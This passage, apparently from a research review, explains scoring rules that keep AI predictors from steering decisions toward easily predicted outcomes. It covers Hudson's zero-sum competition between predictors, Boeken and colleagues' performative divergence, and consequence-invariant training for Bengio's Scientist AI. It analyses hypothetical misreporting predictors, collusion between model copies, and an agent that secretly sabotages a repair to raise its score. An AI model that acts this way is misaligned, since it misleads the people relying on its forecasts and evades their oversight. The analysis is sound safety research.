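*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − [sum of *s*(*p*ⱼ) over all rivals *j*] / (*n* − 1).

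These amounts always add up to zero. With two predictors, each receives the difference between its score and its rival's.

A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so for any given action it still does best by being honest. But its expected reward no longer depends on which action the principal takes. If the factory owner has two honest predictors, each scores 0.625 under the quadratic rule when she overhauls the machine and 0.905 when she patches it, so the difference between their scores is zero either way. A predictor also gains nothing by making outcomes harder to predict, since that would lower both scores equally.

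The principal also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. Under Hudson's *optimistic rule*, she believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. If one predictor gives the overhaul a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.01, she believes 0.75.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, action A would succeed with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. A single predictor scored by the logarithmic rule, with natural logs, gained 0.13 by reporting 0.2 for A. The table shows what happens when it has a rival.

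| Predictor's reports for A and B | Rival's reports for A and B | Action taken | Predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 (honest) | 0.50, 0.25 (honest) | A | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.22 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25 (honest) | B | −0.25 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.25 (honest) | 0.20, 0.25 | A | 0.22 |

A single predictor could safely understate A, because the principal then never took A and so never tested the forecast. When an honest rival forecasts 0.5 for A, the principal believes the rival, takes A anyway, and scores the false forecast. The predictor can change her decision only by exaggerating B, but she then takes B and scores the exaggerated forecast.

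If both predictors understate A, she takes B and each predictor scores zero, the same score as if both were honest. But either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A (last row). The two lies are therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

Hudson's example of the problem is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. If the hospital asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70 percent, which leaves these patients untreated. If it asks for a forecast with and without extra care, a single predictor does best by reporting 90 percent without it and more than 90 percent with it. But if a rival reports the true 20 percent risk with extra care, the hospital treats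 the patients and the first predictor loses heavily.

### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two predictors who all know the true probabilities. It states that with zero-sum scoring and the optimistic rule, the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor honestly forecasts that action's outcome. There is always an equilibrium in which the predictors are honest about all the actions.

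The proof uses the fact that in equilibrium every predictor expects a score of zero. With two predictors, this holds because either one can guarantee itself zero by copying the other's report, so neither expects less. Since the scores add up to zero, neither can expect more.

Now suppose that some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The principal then takes an action that at least one predictor has exaggerated. The predictor with the less favourable forecast for that action can report the truth about it without changing the principal's choice, because the principal ignores the less favourable forecast. That predictor then outscores its rival and has an expected score above zero, which can't happen in equilibrium. So no forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is.

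Suppose instead that a predictor understates the value of the best action. Its rival can report that value truthfully. No other action looks better, so the principal takes the best one, and the honest predictor again expects a score above zero. Every predictor therefore forecasts the best action honestly, and the principal takes it.

Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but competition limits the error. In the example, a predictor can get B chosen by reporting just over 0.5 for it. This exaggeration makes its forecast less accurate, but it still outscores its rival if the rival's forecast for B is even worse. Under the logarithmic rule, equilibrium forecasts for B must therefore lie between about 0.08 and 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, which penalizes extreme errors less, they can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

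The limit is much looser for very bad actions. The patch has a 0.05 chance of working, and a predictor would have to report more than 0.75 to get the owner to choose it. Under the quadratic rule, its rival can therefore report anything from 0 to 0.75 for the patch without risk. The owner learns that the overhaul is better, but not how likely the patch is to work.

The limit becomes tight if some outcome would be extraordinarily good. Suppose B could conceivably lead to an outcome worth 1,000 ordinary successes. A predictor could then get B chosen by giving that outcome a probability of 0.03 percent, which would lower its expected logarithmic score by only about 0.0003. Preventing this would require the rival's forecast for B to be within about one percentage point of the truth.

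Hudson also found a decision rule that makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. The principal takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If the predictors all tell the same lie about an action, each has a reason to change its prediction, because the disagreement would make the principal take that action and so test the predictions. But the rule is useless in practice. If the predictors agreed about the overhaul and gave the patch 0.050 and 0.051, the owner would have to patch the machine even if the overhaul looked better.

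### Why nothing short of zero-sum will do

Hudson also proves a converse. A symmetric scoring rule that can achieve this result for principals with any consistent preferences must be zero-sum in the form above, apart from an added payment that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. A principal could use that payment as a fee to attract predictors, who may not take the job if they expect to earn nothing.

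Subtracting only part of the rival's score fails under the optimistic rule. Suppose the owner subtracts 90 percent of the rival's quadratic score, and two repairs would succeed with probabilities 0.30 and 0.28. The less promising repair is slightly easier to predict, so an honest report on it has an expected score of 0.597, against 0.580 for the other. A predictor keeps a tenth of that difference, or 0.0017, if it gets the less promising repair chosen. To do so, it has to report just over 0.30 instead of 0.28, which lowers its expected score by only 0.0008, so it gains by lying. Subtracting 110 percent creates the opposite problem. If the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.70, a predictor gains by exaggerating the less promising repair's chance of success, because that repair is harder to predict.

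Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise unless developers deliberately build them in. This conclusion applies only to symmetric rules, because Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule rewards even a single predictor for honesty.

### Averaging the forecasts

The optimistic rule may be hard to follow. If one predictor forecasts that an overhaul will probably work and another predicts that it will wreck the machine, few owners would ignore the warning. Hudson shows that with two predictors the principal can instead average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. Her preferences must satisfy *Independence*, meaning that if she prefers one prospect to another, she still prefers it after mixing both with a third prospect in the same proportion. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies this condition.

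Averaging works with two predictors because either one can make up for the other's understatement of the best action, if necessary by understating the alternatives, which the principal won't score. With more predictors, a single honest one may not have enough influence. Suppose seven predictors all report 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. The principal takes B, and no predictor can change this alone, even by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B. This is a bad equilibrium that one honest forecast would have broken under the optimistic rule.

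In the preprint of the paper, Hudson shows that the bad equilibrium doesn't survive if predictors can act together, because all but one of them can exploit the remaining one's error. The principal can also avoid it by usually averaging the forecasts but occasionally leaving out one predictor at random, or by picking one predictor at random and following its forecasts alone. With the latter method she still takes the best action every time, because in equilibrium all the predictors' forecasts point to it.

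### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts work only if each action is described in enough detail, for instance by naming both the repair and the contractor, and that much detail multiplies the number of options.

Suppose the owner has 1,024 repair plans, each with a specific contractor, part and date. She splits them in half and asks, for each half, what would happen if she chose a plan from it. She keeps the better half and repeats the process until one plan is left, which takes ten comparisons.

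The predictors still have an incentive to forecast honestly because they can reason backwards from the last comparison. That comparison is between two single plans, so the main theorem applies and the decision maker will take the better one. In the comparison before it, the predictors know she will end up with the best plan in whichever half she keeps, so an honest forecast for a half is the forecast for its best plan. The same reasoning applies to every earlier comparison, provided the predictors receive no extra fee.

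A single comparison can be enough. The owner first asks a predictor which plan she will choose and scores the answer for ordinary accuracy. She then compares that plan with the set of all the others. This saves her time, but the predictors still have to work out which of the other 1,023 plans is best in order to forecast what would happen if she chose from them.

### Random choice without terrible actions

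Sometimes the principal needs accurate forecasts for actions she won't take. Hudson imagines developers training an AI system that proposes actions. They can carry out only one proposal at a time, so they reward the system for the others based on predicted outcomes. If the predictor steered decisions toward predictable outcomes, the system would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict.

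Chen and colleagues' remedy gives every action some chance, even terrible ones. With two predictors, the principal can limit the random choice to actions she would accept. For example, the owner could take the best-looking repair 98 percent of the time and divide the other 2 percent among repairs with at least a 40 percent chance of success. Hudson proves that, under the optimistic rule, the predictors then honestly forecast every repair that might be chosen, and the owner chooses each repair with the same probability as if she knew the true chances of success.

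A single predictor could defeat this plan by reporting 10 percent for a repair it wanted to exclude. With two predictors, both would have to report too low a figure, and either could gain by reporting honestly and getting the repair back on the list. The scheme also doesn't divide scores by the probability of the chosen action, so a rare action doesn't produce a very large score.

Hudson's proof places three conditions on how she randomizes. Improving an action's forecast must not remove that action from the list, and worsening it must not remove any other action. Changing the forecast for an excluded action must not affect the other actions unless the change puts the excluded action back on the list. The 40 percent threshold meets all three conditions.

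### Two experiments with a small network

Hudson tested the scheme in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with higher expected utility. The predictor was another network, trained on the logarithmic rule. Gradients passed through the principal's decision during training, which pushed the predictor directly toward steering that decision, as in the owner's case.

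One version of the training had no safeguard against steering. Another subtracted the score of a frozen copy of the predictor, which made identical forecasts, from the predictor's own score. A third used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same predictor, and scored them against each other.

| | Ordinary training | Zero-sum training, either version |
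|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the action taken | Rose the most | Rose |
| Accuracy across all actions | Rose, then fell sharply | Kept rising |
| Principal's utility | Levelled off early, at a lower level | Kept rising |

The differences between ordinary and zero-sum training were statistically significant. A user who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have preferred the predictor that steered. Hudson explains that steering reinforces itself. As the forecast for an action becomes less accurate, the predictor gains more by keeping the principal away from that action and less from any correction that would make her more likely to choose it.

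A predictor can learn from competing with an identical copy, even though its score is always zero, because training depends on how the score would change if the predictor's forecast changed and the copy's didn't. In the owner's case, the push toward steering came from a term proportional to the difference between the expected scores for the two repairs. Once the trainer subtracts the copy's score, the expected score is zero for both repairs, so this term disappears and only the ordinary reward for accuracy remains.

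In the second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of retraining it. The first stopped passing gradients through the decision, as if the predictor were learning from old records. The second, competition with an identical copy, gave much the same results, as the calculation above would suggest. The third, competition between two different forecasts, removed steering faster and more completely, and led to higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over stopping the gradients but not over competition with an identical copy.

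Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains when the principal chooses the action in dispute. Her choice then exposes errors about actions she would otherwise rarely take. The main results also held when he averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic rule, added more predictors, trained first on historical data, or excluded actions with below-median expected utility.

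These experiments only partly test the scheme. The simulated principal usually gave every action some chance of being chosen, so errors about bad actions could be exposed even without a rival predictor. The theorem is attractive mainly because it doesn't require her to give every action a chance. The predictors were also small networks trained by following gradients, whereas Hudson is mainly concerned about systems that deliberately search for the best-scoring report.

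Testing the scheme on language models would require many decisions that depend on forecasts. Hudson, discussing *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, his informal account of the project, suggests using simple AI decision makers because human decisions would probably cost too much. He acknowledges that a model might learn not to steer in those artificial cases but still steer in others. On the funding page of Principled Agents, the nonprofit he has since founded, former co-author Johannes Treutlein recommends that Hudson test his ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.

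### When one predictor knows more

The theorems assume that all the predictors have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, their scores no longer cancel. Under the quadratic rule, a predictor's expected score against one rival is twice the difference between the rival's squared error and its own. An honest predictor therefore benefits most when the principal takes the action its rival is most wrong about, as does the last trader in a decision market.

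A weak rival can bring back the original problem. Suppose the owner's second predictor has no information about machines and gives the overhaul a probability of 0.50 and the patch 0.51. If the informed predictor reports 0.75 for the overhaul and 0.05 for the patch, the owner orders the overhaul, and the informed predictor's expected gain is 0.125. If it lowers its forecast for the overhaul to 0.30, she believes the rival about both repairs and chooses the patch. The informed predictor's expected gain is then 0.42, because the rival's forecast for the patch was badly wrong.

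Even equally skilled predictors can mislead the owner if they know different things. Suppose one predictor gives the overhaul a 0.75 probability of working, while its rival has inspected the machine and knows whether the true figure is 0.55 or 0.95, which were equally likely beforehand. Both give replacing the motor a 0.80 probability of working. If both report their beliefs, the owner orders the overhaul only when the rival reports 0.95. The uninformed predictor's forecast for the overhaul is therefore scored only when the true figure is 0.95, so it does better by reporting just under 0.80 than by reporting 0.75. Hudson calls this a major obstacle. The scoring rewards a forecast of what will happen *given that the owner chooses the action*, and her choice reveals what the rival knows.

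Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scheme that would work when predictors have private information. In a report to his funders, he wrote that he had come to believe such a scheme is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. He conjectures that predictors who repeatedly announce forecasts in public would eventually reach the same beliefs. But a predictor might announce a false forecast early to mislead its rivals and gain later, as traders can in ordinary prediction markets.

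In practice, he suggests using two copies of the same model, since they have the same information and no second model has to be trained. However, each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy expects the other to report whatever it reports, it expects a score of zero from any report and has no incentive to be honest. Hudson's solution therefore requires a model that follows *causal decision theory*, considering only what its own report would cause. He says it is an open problem how to ensure this and keep the model from later abandoning the theory. Failing that, he hopes that similarly capable models will find it too hard to guess where they have an advantage, though he doesn't expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

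### Errors under the optimistic rule

The optimistic rule has another weakness when predictors make honest mistakes. It takes the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the action with the best of those forecasts, so it tends to choose actions that the predictors have overestimated.

Suppose the owner can choose between one familiar repair, which both predictors correctly give a 60 percent chance of success, and nine unfamiliar ones, which each have a 50 percent chance. Each forecast for an unfamiliar repair has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 96 percent of the time, at least one of these 18 forecasts will exceed 60 percent, and she will choose an unfamiliar repair. If she averages the two forecasts for each repair, she makes this mistake about 52 percent of the time.

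Hudson argues that with reasonable preferences, a small amount of noise still leads to a nearly optimal choice. That is true here, since the mistaken choice lowers the decision maker's chance of success by only 10 percentage points. The argument is less reassuring when one outcome would be worth 1,000 successes, because a predictor can then change the decision by reporting a false probability of 0.03 percent for that outcome, whether deliberately or by accident.

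### Collusion, and predictors that can act

Two predictors that care only about their scores have nothing to gain from colluding, because their scores add up to zero whatever they report. They could collude if they shared some other interest. In the example with A and B, both could report slightly less than 0.25 for A. The principal would then take B, and neither predictor would lose points. Either could gain about 0.14 by breaking the agreement, so it would hold only if each preferred B by more than that or could trust the other.

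Using copies of one model makes a shared interest more likely, since the copies probably have the same unintended goals. Training works against collusion as long as it reinforces the copy that breaks the agreement, but this requires a copy to make a report that breaks it. Readers of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* raised the same concern about *logical inductors*, theoretical reasoners whose beliefs are prices in a market of trading programs. Pairing each trader with an equally informed duplicate would remove one motive for distorting prices, but designers would still have to keep the traders from learning to cooperate. The prices for untaken actions would also be left over from earlier trading.

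Competition can also make matters worse if a predictor can act on the world as well as forecast it. One reader gives the example of an election that everyone expects Bob to win, where a predictor could bribe Bob to drop out and forecast a win for Alice. Hudson replies that, by default, predictive models can only make predictions.

This defence is weaker for a model that also works as an agent. Suppose one of the owner's predictors can secretly sabotage the overhaul. If she scores it alone, sabotage raises its expected quadratic score from 0.625 to 1. If she scores it against an honest rival that reports a 0.75 chance of success, it can score 1.125 instead of zero by sabotaging the overhaul and forecasting certain failure. Secretly ensuring success and forecasting it with certainty would score only 0.125. Zero-sum scoring gives the highest scores for correctly forecasting outcomes that the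 rival rated unlikely, and here the rival rated failure less likely than success.

### One predictor recommends and another forecasts

Oesterheld questioned whether two predictors with the same information need to compete. In his alternative, one predictor recommends an action and the other forecasts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, then rewards the recommender in proportion to her own utility and the forecaster for accuracy. The forecaster can't affect the decision, so ordinary scoring is enough. Both predictors have an incentive to be honest even if they know different things, which Hudson's scheme can't guarantee.

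Hudson replied that his scheme doesn't require the principal to specify a utility function. He also thinks it is safer for a person to look at the forecasts and choose than for a system to optimize for whatever goal she has written down.

Oesterheld wasn't convinced, pointing out that the principal doesn't need to write down a utility function in advance because she can wait for the outcome and then decide how good it was. She can also ask a single predictor for a full set of forecasts, choose an action herself, and reward the predictor afterwards based on the result. Hudson's scheme requires her to compare whole probability distributions, which are enormous for realistic decisions. Oesterheld thinks people judge a single outcome much better than a distribution, and worries that predictors would search for actions whose forecasts merely look good.

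He did concede that zero-sum scoring has one advantage, which came out of a conversation with Treutlein. Rewarding predictors for results works only for certain preferences, such as maximizing expected utility. It fails for an owner who would rather draw lots than choose which of two workers to lay off. Zero-sum scoring works for her because the predictors' rewards never depend on her preferences.

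Much of the disagreement is about whether the principal judges better before she acts or afterwards. Rating the result afterwards requires less imagination, but in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson objects that it encourages an AI to bribe or threaten her into giving a high rating. Choosing between forecasts removes that incentive, but she can still misread honest forecasts. In the earlier contractor example, the faulty gauge would record a success 60 percent of the time, although the repair works only 30 percent of the time. Two competing predictors would have no reason to favour the faulty gauge. But if the owner asked only what each gauge would show, they would honestly report 0.60 for the faulty gauge and 0.30 for the correct one, and she would choose the faulty gauge herself. Hudson treats this as a separate problem, and solving it would require getting a predictor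 to explain why it expects those readings.

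## Accuracy as a small bonus: the causal analysis of 2025

Hudson's contest needs two predictors with the same information. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Boeken and colleagues presented two ways to reward a single predictor for accuracy without rewarding it for making the outcome easy to predict. They began by asking when a conditional forecast has a correct answer.

### Forecasts that reach the outcome only through the action

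Their analysis uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. The factory owner's decision looks like this:

forecast → repair → outcome

The forecast affects the outcome only through her choice of repair, so an overhaul succeeds with probability 0.75 whatever the forecast was. Boeken and colleagues call such a target *forecast-invariant*.

Now suppose the mechanic also reads the forecast. If it gives the overhaul more than a 0.7 chance, he relaxes, and the overhaul works 60 percent of the time. Otherwise he takes extra care, and it works 80 percent of the time. This adds a second path:

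forecast → mechanic's care → outcome

No forecast for the overhaul can then be correct. If the forecast is above 0.7, the correct number is 0.6, and otherwise it is 0.8. Published forecasts often have this problem. Hudson notes that inflation forecasts change how consumers behave, so if a central bank published a forecast for each possible interest rate, the forecast for the rate it chose would still influence inflation.

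The owner can fix the problem by adding a condition, since "0.8 if the mechanic is careful, 0.6 if he isn't" stays correct after he reads it. The first theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers cases where we know which arrows exist but not the strength or form of the influences. The diagram then guarantees that a correct forecast exists exactly when the conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path stays open, a correct forecast may still exist, as the newspaper's 0.70 did.

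The repair and the outcome must also share no hidden cause. Suppose half of all machines have a cracked housing, which the owner can hear but the predictor doesn't know about. An overhaul works on 90 percent of intact machines and 60 percent of cracked ones. If the forecast for an overhaul is at least 0.7, she overhauls every machine, and 75 percent succeed. If it is lower, she overhauls only the cracked ones, and 60 percent succeed. Forecasts of 0.75 and 0.60 would therefore both match her records. To avoid this, she can tell the predictor what she hears and ask for a separate forecast for each kind of machine.

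Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is most plausible when the predictor reports privately and the decision maker uses only information that the predictor also has. It is much less plausible when the forecast is public, or when a doctor combines a model's forecast with her own impression of the patient.

### When even the forecast for the chosen action is wrong

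Even if a correct forecast exists, the predictor needs a reason to give it. As before, a forecast is observationally correct if it is right about the actions the principal might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the other actions. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam on Route A so that drivers take the more predictable Route B. This forecast is observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

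Under the max rule, an ordinary strictly proper score still rewards observational correctness, but under other decision rules it may not. Suppose the owner tries the cheap patch whenever the predictor gives it at least a 10 percent chance of working. If the predictor honestly reports 0.05 for the patch, she orders the overhaul, and the expected quadratic score is 0.625. If it reports 0.10 instead, she orders the patch, and the expected score is 0.900.

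Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, which rewards honesty under the max rule, can fail in the same way. Suppose the owner pays for an overhaul only if the forecast for it is at least 0.80, and otherwise patches. An honest predictor has an expected score of 0.0025, because the owner patches, while one that reports 0.80 for the overhaul has an expected score of 0.56.

The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues generalizes these examples. It applies to any score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a harder one. All the familiar strictly proper rules meet this condition. For every such score, some decision rules make the best-scoring forecast wrong about an action the principal may take. The proof uses a decision rule that selects the easier-to-predict action only when the forecast for that action is wrong in one particular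 way, so honest forecasts always lead to the harder-to-predict action.

Choosing at random some of the time doesn't remove the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the principal chooses at random a third of the time, and a correct forecast still has a lower expected score (−0.24) than an incorrect one (−0.22).

The theorem rules out a score that works for every decision rule, but not one designed for a single rule, so it is less troubling for a principal who knows which rule she will use and can commit to that rule. But thresholds like the owner's are common. Hudson's hospital, for example, gave extra care only to patients above a certain level of risk.

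### Utility first, accuracy second

The first remedy assumes that the principal takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. She sets the predictor's reward equal to the utility she actually gets, plus a small bonus for accuracy.

Suppose again that the machine can run at full speed (worth 1), run at half speed (worth 0.5) or break down (worth 0). A bold repair leads to full speed with probability 0.6 and a breakdown with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 0.6. A cautious repair always leads to half speed, so its expected utility is 0.5. The owner wants an honest probability for each outcome, not just the expected utility.

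She uses a quadratic accuracy score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expected score of an honest forecast is the average of 1 and the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.76 for the bold repair and 1 for the cautious one.

| What the owner pays | Expected pay, bold repair | Expected pay, cautious repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.760 | 1.000 |
| Utility plus the full accuracy score | 1.360 | 1.500 |
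| Utility plus a tenth of the accuracy score | 0.676 | 0.600 |

The predictor gains by making the bold repair look bad under the first two payments, but not under the third. If the best repair is at least 0.1 better than any other, steering the owner to another one lowers the predictor's utility pay by at least 0.1. The bonus is always between 0 and 0.1, so steering can raise it by at most 0.1. The predictor could at most break even, and Boeken and colleagues rule out ties by requiring the gap to be strictly larger than the maximum bonus. With no reason to change the repair, the predictor does best by earning the highest bonus it can, which requires honest probabilities for all three outcomes.

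This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about expected utility. They require a proper rule to work whatever the predictor believes, including when two repairs are almost equally good. Their proof depends on such near-ties, which can't occur if the owner knows that her repairs differ by more than 0.1.

She has to be sure that the choice matters a lot without knowing which option is better, which is unusual. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this could be true of a high-risk, high-reward yes-or-no decision, such as whether to perform a dangerous operation or run a bold marketing campaign. It is less plausible with a long list of options. Their theorem requires a gap between every pair of actions, and at most ten utilities between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.1 apart. The argument above requires only a gap between the best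 action and the rest, but even that is often missing. If ten utilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best would beat the second best by more than 0.1 only about 35 percent of the time.

The owner doesn't lose much if she is wrong about the gap. Suppose the bold repair's chance of full speed is only 0.51, which makes it just 0.01 better than the cautious one. The predictor's expected reward is then 0.585 for the bold repair and 0.600 for the cautious one, so it steers her to the cautious repair and she loses 0.01. In general, the predictor gains from steering her only if this lowers her expected utility by less than it raises the expected bonus. A bonus of at most 0.1 therefore can't lower her expected utility by more than 0.1, whatever the true gap. She can choose the size of the bonus according to the loss she is willing to risk.

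She doesn't need to know the gap if success and failure are the only outcomes and she cares only about success. Her utility plus the full quadratic score then equals Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule plus a constant. The gap matters when she wants to know more about the outcome than how good it will be.

A small bonus also gives the predictor a weak incentive to be accurate. If it reports 0.7 and 0.3 for the bold repair instead of 0.6 and 0.4, its expected reward falls by 0.001, while its reward differs by about 1 between full speed and a breakdown. A system that learned only from its total reward might need hundreds of thousands of cases to correct the error. A trainer could avoid this by adjusting the forecasts on the bonus alone, with the repair held fixed.

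The remedy still requires the principal to measure her utility, so it keeps the difficulties of paying for results. It also gives the predictor no strict incentive to be honest about the repair she rejects.

### Scoring only the avoidable error

The second remedy doesn't use the principal's utility. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, (1 − *p*)² after a success and *p*² after a failure, which is half the penalty in the quadratic rule used earlier. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

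(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a predictor can reduce it only by changing which action is chosen. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the first term, which they call the *performative divergence*. Other strictly proper scores have their own versions.

| Reports for overhaul and patch | Repair taken | Expected squared error | Divergence |
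|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.05 (honest) | Overhaul | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 (steering) | Patch | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.76 | Patch | 0.5516 | 0.5041 |

The lowest possible divergence is zero for every action, so the predictor no longer gains from actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. This holds under any decision rule, even when the forecast influences the outcome directly, as long as some forecast is correct about the actions that may follow it. The newspaper that scored best by publishing 0.80 would now do best by publishing 0.70, the self-consistent forecast. If several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank run example, they all have zero divergence, so the score doesn't favour the one that saves the bank.

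But the principal doesn't know *q*, and after a single breakdown she can't tell a bad forecast from bad luck. With two outcomes, she can estimate the penalty in a way that is right on average. Suppose two similar machines get an overhaul under the same forecast. She counts each success as 1 and each failure as 0, subtracts the forecast from each result, and multiplies the two differences. The table gives the resulting penalties when the true probability is 0.75.

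| Results | Probability | Penalty for reporting 0.75 | Penalty for reporting 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1600 |
| One runs | 0.3750 | −0.1875 | −0.2400 |
| Both break down | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3600 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0.0225** |

The averages are exactly (*p* − *q*)². Luck cancels out because it affects the two machines independently, whereas a forecast that is too low is too low for both. With *n* overhauls, of which a share *m* succeed, the estimate is (*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1). Without the last term, the expected penalty would include *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, which again rewards the predictor for predictable outcomes.

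Boeken and colleagues prove that any estimate that is right on average preserves the incentive, however noisy. But noise still matters when a predictor has to learn from its penalties. With pairs of overhauls, an honest forecast's penalty has a standard deviation of 0.19, about eight times the average penalty for reporting 0.60. With 100 overhauls under one forecast, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003.

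The method therefore suits a bank or hospital that makes many similar decisions using the same forecasts. It can't score a government's forecast for a single war or the owner's forecast for a single machine.

The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose an overhaul works 95 percent of the time in a mild winter and 55 percent in a harsh one, and the two are equally likely. All the machines face the same winter, so their overhauls tend to fail together, and an honest forecast of 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.04. If the patch works 5 percent of the time in any winter, an honest forecast for it has an expected penalty of zero. The predictor then gains by steering the owner to the patch, just as before.

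Removing the reward for predictability also removes a useful incentive to inspect the machines. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a predictor could raise its expected score by inspecting the machine before reporting. Under divergence scoring, a predictor that inspects each machine and one that reports 0.75 for all of them both expect a penalty of zero, if the machines' hidden conditions vary independently. The owner would have to reward inspection in some other way.

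The score also doesn't protect the owner from a bad decision, because rewarding observational correctness doesn't by itself serve her interests. Boeken (2026) stresses this point in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. In the earlier table, the honest report and the steering report both have a divergence of zero, so the predictor has no reason to prefer one over the other.

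Giving every action some chance of being chosen breaks this tie. If the owner takes the worse-looking repair 1 percent of the time, the false report of 0.01 for the overhaul has an expected divergence of about 0.005, while an honest report still has zero. Unlike the scheme that divides scores by the probability of the chosen action, this doesn't require her to know those probabilities. But she needs at least two outcomes for each repair, and at 1 percent she would wait 200 decisions on average for the second outcome of the rarer repair.

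Random choice and forecast-invariance also simplify training. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a forecaster with enough data and a flexible enough model needs to retrain only once to give correct forecasts for every action, and that further retraining doesn't change those forecasts. The forecaster doesn't need information about how the owner makes her decisions.

If she never chooses at random, her protection depends on the predictor having no other interest in what she does. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* analyzes a predictor with another interest, such as an AI agent that benefits if its plan is approved and reports the plan's chance of success. The principal can correct for this by requiring a higher reported chance than the true chance she wants. Suppose she wants to approve plans with at least a 0.5 chance, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in units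 of squared error. If she requires a report of at least 0.7, an agent whose plan has a 0.5 chance loses exactly 0.04 by reporting 0.7, which cancels the gain from approval. Only agents with better plans gain by meeting the requirement.

This works because exaggerating lowers the agent's score. A predictor that understates the overhaul loses no score, because the owner then never orders one. Even a very small interest in the patch, such as a commission on the parts, would make it lie, and she could not correct for the lie by raising the bar.

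## Training predictors with no stake in consequences, 2025 and 2026

A developer can also keep the scoring rule and change the training process, so that a forecast's consequences never affect how the predictor develops. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, are trying to build a predictor this way. They call the programme *Scientist AI* because the system should explain and predict the world, like an idealized theoretical scientist, without trying to change it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates what they want to avoid with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to predict how the team will do. He can make his prediction more accurate by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

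### Cutting the link between forecasts and training

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warned that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. They proposed training the predictor on a fixed dataset, with an objective that doesn't depend on anything happening outside the computer. A predictor trained this way can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can raise its reward by changing the world.

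They also wanted every question to have exactly one right answer, because a system with a hidden goal could exploit a choice between equally good answers. Action-conditional forecasts don't always have one right answer. Suppose the predictor is certain that the factory owner will patch her machine rather than overhaul it. The probability of success given an overhaul is the probability of a successful overhaul divided by the probability of an overhaul. Both are zero, so the ratio is undefined and any forecast fits. The causal question of what would happen if something made her order an overhaul still has one answer.

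*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a danger besides real feedback. A system could work out that biased forecasts would reduce its future errors, for instance by persuading engineers to give it more computing power. So training must also avoid rewarding the accuracy that a system expects to have after deployment.

### What consequence-invariant training allows

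*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned these ideas into a definition of *consequence-invariant training*. Under this definition, neither the updates to a predictor nor the choice between saved versions may depend on the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The developer fixes the dataset before training starts, and nothing the deployed predictor causes feeds back into that training run. The developer also may not select later predictors by their results in deployment. Observations made after deployment may go into a larger dataset for a new run, but only as ordinary records.

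The predictor is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from the dataset and some initial assumptions by the rules of probability. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Suppose the developer has records of thousands of repairs, and the posterior gives an overhaul a 0.75 chance of success and a patch a 0.05 chance. If training covers both questions, a forecast of 0.01 for the overhaul raises the loss whichever repair the owner later chooses. Scoring forecasts against outcomes can't guarantee this penalty, because only the chosen repair produces an outcome. But nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for such a wide range of questions, and the paper sets out requirements for a training method without supplying a complete one.

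The table applies the definition to some common practices.

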